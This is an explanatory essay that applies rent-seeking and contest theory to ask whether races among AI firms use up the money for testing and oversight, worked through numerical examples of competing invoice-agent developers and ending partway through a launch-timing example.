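# Does competition among AI firms use up the money for safety?

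## Rents, contests and the money that pays for oversight

Rent dissipation occurs when rivals spend so much on winning a prize that little or none of its value remains. Economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to explain the cost of lobbying for tariffs and import licences, and others later applied it to research races between firms. Competition among AI firms now looks similar, because they spend heavily to be first with a more capable product and the leader may earn far more than the rest. These firms also pay for much of the testing and supervision of their own products, so a race that uses up their profits might also use up the money for safety.

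It is not obvious that competition among AI firms uses up the money for safety. Few economists have applied contest theory to AI firms' safety budgets, and much of the argument for a link is inferred from similar cases.

### Three firms with the same product

Take three firms that sell the same kind of AI agent. An agent, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe it in *An Economy of AI Agents*, is a system that accepts a general instruction and then forms and carries out a complex plan on its own, dealing with other parties where it has to. Suppose this one pays a company's invoices. Each firm has a new version nearly ready and plans to check it for eight weeks, but each could ship after four. Whoever ships first will sign up most of the large customers. (All the numbers about these three firms are invented, for illustration.)

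Suppose three firms each plan to check a new AI agent for eight weeks before releasing it. One firm cuts its checks to four weeks, and the other two do the same because they would lose customers if they waited. All three ship a month early with half the planned checking, and none gains on the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, describes the same pattern, in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and their relative positions hardly change.

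A firm's *tempo* is how fast it develops, releases and acts through AI systems. Rivals' tempo is *equalized* when they are equally fast. The harm came from the three firms matching each other at a speed that left less time for checking. Equal speed is harmless in itself, and the firms were equally fast at eight weeks too.

The firms hope to win a *rent*. In a usage that goes back to the economist David Ricardo, rent is payment beyond what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. David Henderson, writing for Econlib, gives the example of a worker who earns $150,000 but would stay for anything over $130,000, and so collects $20,000 in rent. For a firm, rent is profit above what it needs to stay in the market, and here it means the extra profit from leading in AI. The firms think this profit could be large and lasting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a study of how AI developers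 delegate their research to AI agents, cites the firms' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

A *contest* is a competition in which every entrant pays its costs whether it wins or loses. A losing firm does not get its engineers' wages back, for example. If the lead in invoice agents is worth $300 million and each of the three firms spends $100 million pursuing it, together they spend as much as the prize is worth. The *dissipation ratio*, which is total spending divided by the value of the prize, is then one. If each firm spent $50 million, the ratio would be one half.

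Dissipation in this sense does not always mean waste. In *The economic theory of rent seeking*, Tollison (2012) writes that ordinary competition for profit creates new products and moves resources to better uses, and that the theory of rent-seeking does not condemn it. Money spent on an AI race buys better agents, among other things. But safety budgets depend on how much money the firms have left after that spending.

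The *developer* builds an AI model and the *deployer* puts it to work in a product or business. Either could pay to make it safer, but they have different reasons to. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of competing travel agencies that rent a chatbot from a model provider. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, while in the basic version of Tsoy's model the provider loses nothing directly.

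### What a safety budget buys

A firm's *safety budget* is the money, staff time, compute and calendar time it gives to testing, verification, monitoring and oversight. (Compute means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them.) For the invoice agent, the budget would start with tests before release, in which staff give the agent forged and contradictory invoices and see what it pays. After release, somebody has to review its work, perhaps by approving every payment above some sum, and somebody has to watch its activity for signs of trouble. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* similarly distinguishes monitoring agents for harmful behaviour from checking the quality of their goals, plans and results. Developers can hand both jobs to other AI agents, which saves staff time but uses compute and leaves open who checks those agents.

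Human review is the expensive part of oversight, and wages are only some of the cost. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can undermine an agent's core value to the firm deploying it, which is that it works by itself. If a clerk must approve each payment, the agent can make payments only as fast as the clerk can approve them.

Outside audits also belong in the safety budget, though they currently provide limited oversight. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an essay on control over frontier AI (the most capable systems), outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The essay also treats time as a separate condition of oversight, because a check is of little use once the outcome can no longer change.

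Safety research needs calendar time as well as money, but time is easy to overlook because firms are not billed for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips. In the reference case, customers get 45 percent of compute, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Extra safety compute must therefore come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also slows that research, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives. Conversely, a firm that keeps its safety staff and chips but brings its release dates forward should have less time to build up that knowledge, a cut in safety resources that its accounts may not show.

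### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists tried to measure what monopolies and tariffs cost society, and found very small losses. One well-known study estimated the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 percent of national product. Harvey Leibenstein suggested that firms sheltered from competition grow lazy and let their costs rise. Gordon Tullock offered another explanation in his 1967 paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, arguing that firms had already spent much of the profit from this shelter on getting it. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) gives the example of a firm that can win a $100 monopoly profit by spending $99. The firm will do so, and proper accounts will then show a profit of $1.

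Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently and named it in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which studied countries that rationed imports by licence. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to a firm's capacity, as in India, an owner could have good reason to build more plant while the existing plant stood partly idle. Krueger valued the rents at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and those from import licences alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. Tollison misreads these figures as the amounts wasted. They measure the value of the rents, and as Henderson notes, Krueger did not try to estimate what share of that value competitors spent competing for them.

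In a working paper, *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, Richard Posner (1974) assumed that firms compete to become monopolists and keep spending until their expected profit is zero. If ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000, so together they spend the full value of the prize. The published article of 1975 keeps this assumption, which Posner defended as standard economics, reasonable until better evidence came along, rather than as a finding. Tollison thinks it more plausible that rivals usually spend less than the prize is worth, and in contest models the share they spend depends on the rivals and the rules. Doraszelski (2012), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, shows that the standard result for research races, that competing firms invest too much, depends critically on the winner taking everything. If several AI firms can prosper side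 by side, applying that result to them requires further argument.

Even if Posner is right and a race uses up its entire prize, one firm could still end up very rich, because zero expected profit is an average over everyone who entered. In the example, the winner paid $100,000 for something worth $1 million and is $900,000 ahead, while the nine losers are each out $100,000.

### Two routes from competition to less safety

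Competition could lower safety in two ways that people often run together.

On the *incentive route*, a firm lowers its chance of winning with each unit of money or time it gives to safety. This happened to the three invoice firms, though none of them was short of cash. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this route when it warns that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation may fall behind rivals that put speed first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan's companion paper on competing laboratories, gives a theoretical example. In its model, installed compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so racing never leaves them short of resources. Three competing laboratories still go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field in 18 months, compared with 69 months under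 a common rule. They rush because each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe, a *shared hazard* that falls on all of them. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not a forecast.

On the *budget route*, competition removes the profits that would have paid for safety. Posner made an early form of this argument in his working paper, in a passage about the social responsibility of large corporations. People generally assumed that a company with some monopoly power could afford to take on extra costs for the public good. Posner answered that if the company had spent its expected rents on getting the monopoly, those rents were now fixed costs, and any further cost would put it in danger of bankruptcy. He made an exception for monopolies won under uncertainty, where the winner has paid less than the monopoly is worth. Posner was not writing about AI, but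 the exception matters a good deal there because nobody knows beforehand who will lead. The budget route will probably hurt the firms that fall behind before it hurts the leader, and it may not hurt the leader at all.

The remedies differ as well. Giving each of the three invoice firms $50 million leaves the incentive to ship after four weeks as strong as before. Requiring all three to spend eight weeks on checks removes that incentive, but a firm that has run out of money may still do the checks poorly. Real firms may well face both pressures at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic study of frontier AI, says that the owners and managers of AI startups probably feel pressure to survive as well as to compete for dominance, despite their high valuations.

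### Zero profit and zero safety spending

A race that drives profits to zero can still leave money for safety, because zero profit in economics means that revenue covers all costs, including a normal return to the owners. The importers in Krueger's study competed their rents away and still earned enough to stay in business. Firms in competitive industries pay for buildings and staff, and they also pay for safety where they cannot avoid it.

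Suppose it costs $100 a month to serve one customer of the invoice agent, including $8 for checking. If no firm can sell the agent without the checks, competition pushes the price down to about $100, and every firm earns zero economic profit while spending $8 per customer on safety. Now suppose a firm can drop the checks and no buyer, insurer or court will react. It charges $92, the others follow or lose their customers, and economic profit is again zero.

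Safety spending is *required* if a firm cannot sell, operate or get insurance without it, and *discretionary* if no buyer, law or expected loss forces the firm to make it. When competition leaves a firm with less money, it threatens mainly the discretionary spending.

How much of AI safety is already required is open to dispute. In Tsoy's model, much safety spending pays for itself because accidents cost the deployer money, and competition generally leads deployers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. This counts against a simple race to the bottom. But the model covers only lesser errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and not catastrophic risks. Even for these errors, the provider of the AI model may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit. The incentive weakens further when the harm falls on others. *AI Misalignment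 and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) argues that those who invest in AI may not count all the damage that agents do to other firms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that developers have a profit motive for safety only if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation. Governments can also turn optional safety spending into required spending, for instance by obliging developers to carry insurance and letting insurers set minimum precautions.

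Investors, as well as profits, can pay for safety, sometimes years before a firm earns anything. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured, spread over four years, to research on keeping superintelligent AI under control. By Gan's reading of one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Revenue may have covered part of that, but spending so much ahead of sales usually requires backers who expect a return later. We therefore can't judge from a current loss whether a firm can afford to test its products. The budget route could still operate through expectations, because investors who foresee the race consuming the rents should offer less money and may want what they do offer spent on speed. This conjecture needs evidence from the firms' own financing.

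### What would tell the routes apart

Much of the testimony about competition does not show whether firms cut corners because they lack money or because they fear coming second. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, includes a passage in which the information company Wolters Kluwer writes that some vendors may cut corners "in the name of staying competitive". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one expert changed their scores after tracing severe scenarios back to corner-cutting and pressure to deploy.

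Evidence for the incentive route would be stronger if firms with plenty of cash shortened their tests when a rival drew close, then lengthened them without a subsidy once a common rule bound every firm. Firms that regularly hold back a finished product for more testing while a rival is about to release would count against it. A test of the budget route is whether discretionary safety work shrinks when a firm's finances worsen for reasons unrelated to the race, such as a general fall in lending. Trailing firms should also cut more than the leader. Rich firms with small safety budgets would be hard to explain by this route, as would firms that keep large safety budgets while losing money year after year.

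A correlation between competition and safety spending cannot separate the effect of lower prices from that of greater urgency, because a rival's new release tends to cause both at the same time. Spending figures also leave out how long safety work took, so a researcher would need release dates and the length of test periods as well as the accounts.

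## How much of the prize a single race consumes

Posner assumed that rivals spend the full value of a prize, while Tollison thought they usually spend less. Either can be right. Among equal firms, the answer depends on how many compete and how much an extra dollar improves a firm's chances. Among unequal firms, the strongest usually keeps something. (All amounts in this section are illustrations, in millions of dollars.)

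### The Tullock contest

In 1980 Tullock described a contest that works like a raffle. Each firm buys as many tickets as it likes, one ticket wins, and nobody gets a refund. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the general form. If firm i spends xᵢ in a contest among n firms, its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r is the contest's *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. When r is 0, spending makes no difference. When r is 1, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent, as in a raffle. When r is 2, a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival is four times as likely to win.

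Suppose the lead in invoice agents is worth 90 to the three invoice firms from before, r is 1, and two of the firms spend 20 each. If the third spends 10, it has a one in five chance of winning 90, which is worth 18, so it expects a profit of 8. If it spends 20, its chance is one in three and it expects a profit of 10. If it spends 30, its chance rises to three in seven, but its expected profit falls to 8.6. Its best choice is therefore 20, and the same is true for the other two firms. No firm can do better by changing its own spending alone, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. Together the firms spend 60 on a prize worth 90. The winner makes a profit of 70 and the other two lose 20 each, for an average profit of 10 per firm.

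The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Firm i expects a profit of pᵢV − xᵢ, where V is the value of the prize. It goes on spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which means that

V · r · xᵢʳ⁻¹ · (sum of the rivals' xⱼʳ) / (sum of all xⱼʳ)² = 1

Equal firms all spend the same amount x, so the rivals' sum is (n−1)xʳ and the full sum is nxʳ. The left-hand side then shrinks to r(n−1)V/(n²x), and each firm spends

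x = r(n−1)V/n²

All n firms together spend r(n−1)V/n, so the dissipation ratio is r(n−1)/n. Each firm wins V/n on average and keeps V(n − r(n−1))/n². For a prize of 90 this gives:

| Firms | r | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 22.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.1 | 81 | 0.9 |

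As more firms join, each one spends less but the total goes up. With three firms, nothing is left once r reaches 1.5.

The formula works only up to r = n/(n−1), which is 1.5 for three firms and 2 for two. At r = 1.6, it implies that each of the three firms spends 32 to win an average of 30, so a firm would do better to stay out. *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games* (Perez-Castrillo and Verdier, 1992) works out all the equilibria in which contestants choose definite amounts. In one equilibrium at r = 1.6, two firms spend 36 each and the third spends nothing. The total is 72, less than the 90 that the three firms spend at r = 1.5, so a slightly more decisive race can use up less of the prize if it drives a firm away.

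Corchón cites a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that Tullock's formula follows from a short list of conditions. One is that the chances must not depend on whether we count in dollars or cents. Another is that when one contender leaves, the odds between the others stay the same. Corchón finds this condition debatable, and it could easily fail in AI markets. If a developer of cheap models dropped out, most of its customers might go to the next cheapest developer instead of spreading across the rest.

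### Competitive pressure

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, describes competitive pressure as how much a firm's chance of winning rises for each extra unit it invests while its rivals' investment stays the same. When the three firms spend 20 each and r is 1, one more unit of spending raises a firm's chance by about 1.1 percentage points. That increase is worth 1, the same as the unit costs, so the firm stops there. If r is 1.5, the same unit raises the chance by about 1.7 points and is worth 1.5, so the firms keep spending until each reaches 30.

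The slope is flat in a pure lottery. Dafoe also expects it to be flat when a firm is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, and steep when rivals are nearly level. The steeper the slope, the more a firm gives up by paying for tests, so the slope measures how strong the incentive route is.

Some critics object that buyers often pay extra for safe products, and that competition makes products too dangerous only when the harm falls on outsiders. Dafoe replies partly by suggesting that "safety" should refer only to the part that does not help a firm win, since competition will supply the rest. This is close to what discretionary safety spending means here. Dafoe also thinks a firm could rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up in a closer race. On that view, a race can lower safety even without harm to outsiders, though such harm makes the problem much worse.

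### Free entry

The number of firms is fixed in the table, but profits attract entrants. Suppose any firm can join the race at a fixed cost of 10, and r is 1. With three firms, each expects to make 10 from the race, which just covers the cost of joining. A fourth firm would reduce that to 5.6 each, so it stays out. The three firms spend 60 on the race and 30 on joining it, which uses up the whole prize of 90. Corchón gets the same number of firms from a general formula, in which the 10 stands for what a firm could have earned doing something productive instead.

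Firms may keep a little of the prize because the number of entrants must be a whole number. If joining costs 6, three firms enter and each keeps 4, since a fourth would lose money.

Free entry also undoes most of the benefit of a less decisive race. If r falls to 0.5, three firms spend only 30 on the race instead of 60. But if joining costs 10, their higher profits attract two more firms. The five firms then spend 36 on the race and 50 on joining, for a total of 86 out of the prize of 90. If a frontier AI model requires a huge initial outlay on chips, the few firms that can afford it might each earn much more than they spend on the race, yet keep little after paying for the chips.

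### When the highest effort always wins

If the firm that spends the most is certain to win, economists call the race an *all-pay auction*, because every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the item. The Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction as r grows without limit.

In a race between two equal firms for a prize of 100, if one planned to spend 50, the other would spend 51 and win. The first would then go to 52, and so on up to 100, where the loser would do better to spend nothing. But then the winner would need to spend almost nothing, and the bidding would start again. Neither firm can settle on a predictable amount, so in equilibrium each picks its spending at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A firm that spends 30 then wins 30 percent of the time and collects 30 on average, so its average profit is zero. The same is true of any other amount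 in the range.

Each firm spends 50 on average, so together they spend the value of the prize on average. In half of all races they spend more than that. The winner gains 33 on average and the loser loses 33. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, proved that any number of equal firms together spend, on average, exactly what the prize is worth, and that each expects zero profit. Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, extends the zero-profit result to identical contestants with much more general costs. Two firms use up the whole prize on average in an all-pay auction, compared with half of it in the raffle.

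If the prize is worth 100 to one firm and 80 to the other, the weaker firm will never spend more than 80, so the stronger one could spend slightly more than that, win for certain and keep nearly 20. In equilibrium, the stronger firm's expected profit is exactly 20. It spends a random amount between 0 and 80, or 40 on average. The weaker firm stays out one time in five and otherwise spends a random amount up to 80, so it averages 32 across all races. Together they spend 72 on average. The weaker firm wins 40 percent of the time, so its expected winnings of 32 only just cover its spending. A third firm that valued the prize at 60 would not compete.

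This result goes back to Hillman and Riley (1989), who used it in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* to explain why few groups actively lobby and why they spend so little compared with what they stand to gain. The firms spend much less when the prize is worth far less to one of them than to the other. If it is worth 20 to the weaker firm, they spend a total of 12 and the stronger keeps 80. If it is worth 99, they spend about 98.5 and the stronger keeps 1.

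Both firms do better when the contest is less decisive. In a raffle with r = 1, firms that value the prize at 100 and 80 spend about 44 in total, leaving the stronger firm an expected profit of about 31 and the weaker firm about 16.

It is hard to say where AI markets fall between the raffle and the auction. If customers move to the most capable model as soon as it appears, r is high. If they stay with a supplier because of habit, price or the trouble of moving their data, r is lower. It probably also varies by product. A programmer can try a rival's coding agent in an afternoon, while a company that has connected an invoice agent to its bank may not switch for years.

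### Head starts and equalized tempo

An AI firm can be ahead of a rival because it is faster or because it started earlier. The example in which two firms value the prize at 100 and 80 can represent a difference in speed, since Baye and colleagues point out that unequal valuations may stand for unequal abilities. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both firms, but the slower one must spend $1.25 to make the progress that its rival makes with $1. On average, the faster firm again keeps 20, and each firm now spends 40.

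A *head start* is an advantage a firm has before the contest begins, which its rivals must spend to overcome. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) adds this advantage to whatever the firm then spends. If one firm begins with progress worth 20, its rival has to spend 20 to catch up. The firm with the head start expects to keep 20, and the rival expects nothing. In general, a firm with a head start of h over its closest rival expects to keep h, up to the full value of the prize. If the head start is worth 100 or more here, the rival gives up and neither firm spends anything.

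| Two firms, prize of 100 | Leader spends | Rival spends | Total | Leader keeps | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level and equally fast | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival pays $1.25 for each $1 of the leader's progress | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Leader has a head start of 20 | 32 | 48 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

If the slower firm becomes as fast as the leader, and neither has a head start, total spending rises from 80 to 100 and the leader's expected profit falls from 20 to zero. The firm that catches up still expects zero profit, although it wins more often than before.

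In the model, a firm's profit disappears only when its rival is both level with it and equally fast. A firm that is six months ahead of an equally fast rival stays six months ahead and keeps whatever that lead is worth.

The raffle gives a milder version of the same result. Suppose one of two firms has such a strong reputation that it would win 80 percent of the time if both spent the same. By Corchón's formula, each firm then spends 14.4 on a prize of 90, compared with 22.5 when they are evenly matched. The favourite's expected profit is 57.6 and the other firm's is 3.6. If the favourite loses its advantage, its expected profit drops to 22.5, which still leaves some money for safety, whereas the all-pay auction leaves none.

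None of these contest models contains a safety budget, so the link to safety is an inference. In the all-pay auction, the leader's 20 is the only expected profit in the industry, so only that profit could fund discretionary safety work. It disappears if a rival catches up. But even without a rival, the leader might have paid the money to shareholders or put it into the next race instead of spending it on safety.

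### How well the assumptions fit AI

The results so far assume that the prize is fixed in size, only one firm wins, the spending produces nothing else of value, and firms can always fund it. AI markets fit none of these assumptions well. Some of the resulting errors overstate how much of the prize a race consumes, and others understate it.

Money spent on better agents probably enlarges the market for agents. Corchón allows for this by letting the prize grow with total effort. Suppose r is 1, and each dollar the three invoice firms spend adds 50 cents to a prize that starts at 90. Under Corchón's equation, each firm then spends 40 instead of 20, and the prize grows to 150. Each firm still expects to keep only 10, because the firms' combined spending rises by 60, as much as the prize does.

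If the market grows for some other reason, the effect on profits depends on the kind of lead a firm has. When the prize in the all-pay auction doubles to 200, a firm with a head start worth 20 still earns only 20, while total spending rises from 80 to 180. The faster firm in the table gains more, because it keeps a fifth of any prize and would earn 40. Equal firms still earn nothing. Siegel notes that a more valuable prize can leave contestants worse off, since weaker rivals become willing to spend more. High forecasts for the AI market are therefore a poor guide to how much money its leaders will have to spare.

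The size of the prize may also matter because of firms' attitudes to risk. The calculations above assume that firms care only about average profit. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, find that if each extra dollar of winnings matters sufficiently less to contestants than the one before, they can spend more than a small prize is worth but less than a large prize is worth. If AI firms value winnings this way, they may spend much less than a very large prize is worth.

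Several AI firms could prosper side by side, but that alone does not change the result of the raffle, because pᵢ can stand for a firm's share of the prize as well as its chance of winning all of it. Three firms that divide a market of 90 in proportion to their spending still spend 60 in total. Profits are higher if the firms do not compete for part of the market. Suppose 30 of the 90 comes from customers who will never switch, split equally among the firms. The firms then compete for only 60, spend 40 in total, and keep nearly 17 each instead of 10.

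Extra prizes help some firms more than others. In Siegel's all-pay model, when firms differ, the number that expect a profit normally equals the number of prizes. But three identical firms competing for two equal prizes still expect no profit, because each spends heavily to avoid being the one left out. Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, varies the number of winners and finds that total effort is greatest when half the contestants can expect to win. So a market with room for several winners, or a rule that creates such a market, could increase total spending on the race.

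The three firms would have no more money for discretionary safety even if their spending were not pure waste. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2018) points out that the raffle's equations also describe ordinary firms selling to customers whose total spending is fixed. In this interpretation, the firms spend their 60 making products that people want, and a high dissipation ratio means low prices, but each firm still keeps only 10.

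However, the effort may itself be safety work. If large customers choose the invoice agent that makes the fewest wrong payments, firms compete by checking more, and a more decisive contest leads them to spend more on checks.

Firms also recover some of the money, since a firm that loses the race can still use its chips to serve customers or rent them out. If every firm recovers half of what it spends, a dollar of effort costs 50 cents, and by Corchón's formula the three firms spend 40 each instead of 20. Their total outlay of 120 exceeds the prize of 90, but each still expects to keep 10. AI firms may therefore not have used up their rents, even if their spending on data centres exceeds any plausible profit from leading.

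Timing can instead raise the share of the prize that firms spend. The calculations so far assume that each firm chooses its spending without seeing what the others spend, but AI firms often announce their investments. Hinnosaar shows that visible spending raises the total, because early firms spend more to discourage later ones. With r = 1, five firms that move one after another, each seeing the total so far, spend more in total than 24 firms that move at once, which would together spend 96 percent of the prize. This result assumes that each firm chooses only once. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) finds that in a race with many rounds, an early win may instead discourage the firm that is behind.

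A shortage of cash protects expected profits, but it does little for safety while the race lasts. Suppose two equal firms compete in the all-pay auction for a prize of 100, and neither can raise more than 30. Both spend all 30, and luck decides the winner. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so each expects a profit of 20, whereas firms with unlimited funds would expect none. (A legal cap on spending would have a similar effect.) But only the winner makes a profit, and only after the race. During the race, when both firms should be testing their agents, they have no money left.

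Suppose the prize is worth 100 and only one firm is short of cash, with just 30 to spend. The richer firm can win by spending slightly more than 30, for a profit of nearly 70, so its extra cash works much like a head start. If investors give the poorer firm another 70, that advantage disappears and the richer firm's expected profit falls to zero.

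## Races that repeat and races to launch first

AI firms release one model after another, so a single release rarely settles the race. Repetition could protect rents, because an early winner may put its rivals off spending. It could also use rents up, if firms keep losing their leads and paying to regain them. Which of these happens depends largely on how easily a rival can overturn a lead. (The amounts in this section are again illustrations, in millions of dollars.)

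### When an early win discourages both firms

Suppose two of the invoice firms compete over three releases, and the firm with the better agent in two of them wins a prize of 100. Each release is a raffle with r = 1, and the firms learn who won before they spend on the next.

This race is easiest to solve from the end. If each firm has won one release, the third is an ordinary raffle for 100, in which each firm spends 25 and expects to keep 25. In the second release, one firm is ahead. If the leader wins, it collects 100. If it loses, the firms are level and it expects 25, so winning is worth 75 to the leader. Winning is worth only 25 to the firm behind, because it would then draw level. The leader therefore spends 14 and the other firm 5, and the leader wins three times in four. In the first release, when the firms are level, each spends 16.

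A firm that falls behind cuts its spending because it has little hope of winning, and the leader can then spend less too. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. Over the whole race the two firms together spend 64 on average, more than the 50 they would spend if one release decided everything. But extending the race to the best of five leaves the total at about 64.

Deng and colleagues ask whether a race that goes on long enough must consume the whole prize. In their model, two firms fight a series of battles, and almost any rule can turn the record of wins and losses into a final winner. They prove that total spending is always less than

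(1 − kᴸ) × V

where V is the value of the prize, L is the smallest number of battles in which a firm could win the race, and k is the share of the prize each firm would keep if there were only one battle. In the raffle k is 1/4, and in a best-of-three race L is 2, so the firms must spend less than 15/16 of the prize. Some of the prize always survives. But the limit rises towards the full prize as L grows, so it leaves open whether very long races come close to using everything up.

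In a tug-of-war, a firm wins the prize once it has won some fixed number of battles more than its rival. Every loss takes one off its lead, so the race could in principle go on forever. By Deng and colleagues' equations, with r = 1, a firm that is one win ahead wins the next battle 81 percent of the time, and a firm two ahead wins it 98 percent of the time, even if final victory requires a lead of a hundred. The firm behind has practically given up long before the end, and the two firms never spend more than about 63 percent of the prize.

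Deng and colleagues trace this to *exchangeability*, which means that the order of past wins and losses does not affect the rest of the contest. In a best-of-five race, a firm that won, lost and won again is in the same position as one that won twice and then lost. An early win therefore never loses its effect, however many battles follow, and a lucky start can grow into a lasting advantage. Deng and colleagues prove that symmetric contests of this kind always leave the firms a share of the prize, no matter how long the contests last.

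### Leads that are easily lost

In a *consecutive-win contest*, the prize instead goes to the first firm to win a certain number of battles in a row. A single loss wipes out a firm's whole lead and puts its rival one ahead. The table compares this contest with the tug-of-war, using Deng and colleagues' equations with r = 1.

| Wins needed | Share of prize spent if the winner must be that many ahead | Share spent if the winner must win that many in a row |
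|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 68% |
| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 10 | 63% | 94% |

The share approaches 100 percent as the required number of consecutive wins grows. The firm behind always has a reason to keep spending, because one good release would put it ahead.

Deng and colleagues prove that two firms spend nearly the whole prize on a race if and only if the race has *transient dominance*, which means that each firm will almost certainly be close to defeat at some point before the race ends. A firm close to defeat expects almost no further profit, and it has already spent money to get there, so it can't have expected much profit at the start either. Because this is true of both firms, little of the prize is left as profit. Even a tug-of-war meets the condition if winning requires a long lead and there is some chance after each battle that the score resets to zero.

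Their *iterated incumbency contest* is closer to a technology market. A coin toss makes one firm the incumbent. In each round, technology or customers' tastes may change, which lets the challenger fight for the incumbent's place. The fight favours the incumbent. For example, the challenger might have to win two battles before the incumbent wins one. The firm that is the incumbent after the last round takes the prize.

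If the market changes in every round and each battle is a raffle with r = 1, the incumbent has a seven-in-eight chance of surviving each round. The firms spend 31 percent of the prize when there is one round, 80 percent when there are five, and 90 percent when there are ten. The incumbent spends heavily to avoid becoming the challenger, because the challenger's position is worth very little, but over enough rounds it will probably become the challenger anyway.

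When the incumbent is stronger, the firms spend more of the prize in the long run but less in the short run. If the challenger must win three battles, the firms eventually spend 99.8 percent of the prize, but only 26 percent in the first ten rounds. A strong incumbent's advantage could therefore protect much of a firm's rent if the firm expects the AI race to end after a handful of major releases, but almost none if the race goes on for decades.

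Deng and colleagues connect this result to the *Red Queen effect*. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that a species must keep adapting to hold its place among other species that are also adapting. Their examples among firms are Nokia in mobile phones, Kodak in film and Blockbuster in video rental. Each had built its lead on one technology and lost much of it when smartphones, digital cameras and fast internet connections arrived.

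In these models, the prize comes only at the end, whereas AI firms earn revenue after every release. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which prizes along the way weaken the discouragement effect, so regular sales may keep trailing firms in the race. A heavy penalty for losing can have a similar result, because a firm facing ruin may spend more when it is behind. Deng and colleagues' model also has only two firms. They conjecture that its main lessons hold for more, but leave a thorough study to others.

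### Firms that move in turn

In the races above, firms choose their spending for each release at the same time. We saw that in a single race, firms use up more of the prize if they commit to their spending one after another and can see what earlier firms have spent.

In the earlier example, three firms chose their spending at the same time, and each spent 20 on a prize of 90 and expected to keep 10. If they chose in turn, by Hinnosaar's method they would spend 32, 24 and 15, and expect to keep 8.7, 6.3 and 4.0. Firms that move earlier do better than those that move later, but even the first does worse than if all three chose at once, because the others cut their spending by less than it adds to its own.

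The share of the prize that firms together spend rises quickly with the number of firms. Three firms that move in turn spend 79 percent, and four spend 91 percent. Ten firms would spend about 99.9 percent, by Hinnosaar's approximation for larger contests. Hinnosaar concludes that 5 to 10 firms are enough to bring total spending very close to the full value of the prize. One might expect roughly that many firms at the front of a costly industry.

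In a large sequential contest, the earliest firm accounts for about half of all spending and the next for about a quarter. Although the market is highly concentrated, the biggest firm can't raise its profit by cutting its spending, because the smaller firms would then expand. A large market share is therefore weak evidence that an AI firm has money to spare for safety.

AI firms choose their spending many times, not once as in this model. Hinnosaar argues in the published version that the outcome would be the same if firms could spread their spending over several periods, since they gain by letting rivals see their spending early. The only proof so far covers two firms. The advantage of moving early also depends on the contest. *Contests with Sequential Entry and Incomplete Information*, by Deng, Fu and colleagues, studies an all-pay auction in which firms arrive in turn and have private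 information, and finds that later movers always expect a larger profit. AI firms hide much from each other, including how much progress they get for their money, so it isn't clear that announcing a huge investment first is an advantage.

### The race to launch first

Firms can also compete over when to launch, and pay for an earlier date with testing time instead of money.

Suppose two firms have each finished building an invoice agent and plan to test it for 12 months. Launching first is worth 30 more than launching second. Each month of testing a firm skips costs it 5, because the agent makes more mistakes and the firm has to pay refunds and repair its reputation.

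If one firm plans to launch after 12 months, its rival can launch after 11, losing 5 in testing but gaining 30 from being first. The firm that planned on 12 would then do better to launch after 10, and so on down to 6 months. At that point the leader has lost 30 by skipping half the planned testing, which cancels the 30 it gains from being first. Neither firm will launch any earlier, because it would do better to come second and finish its tests.

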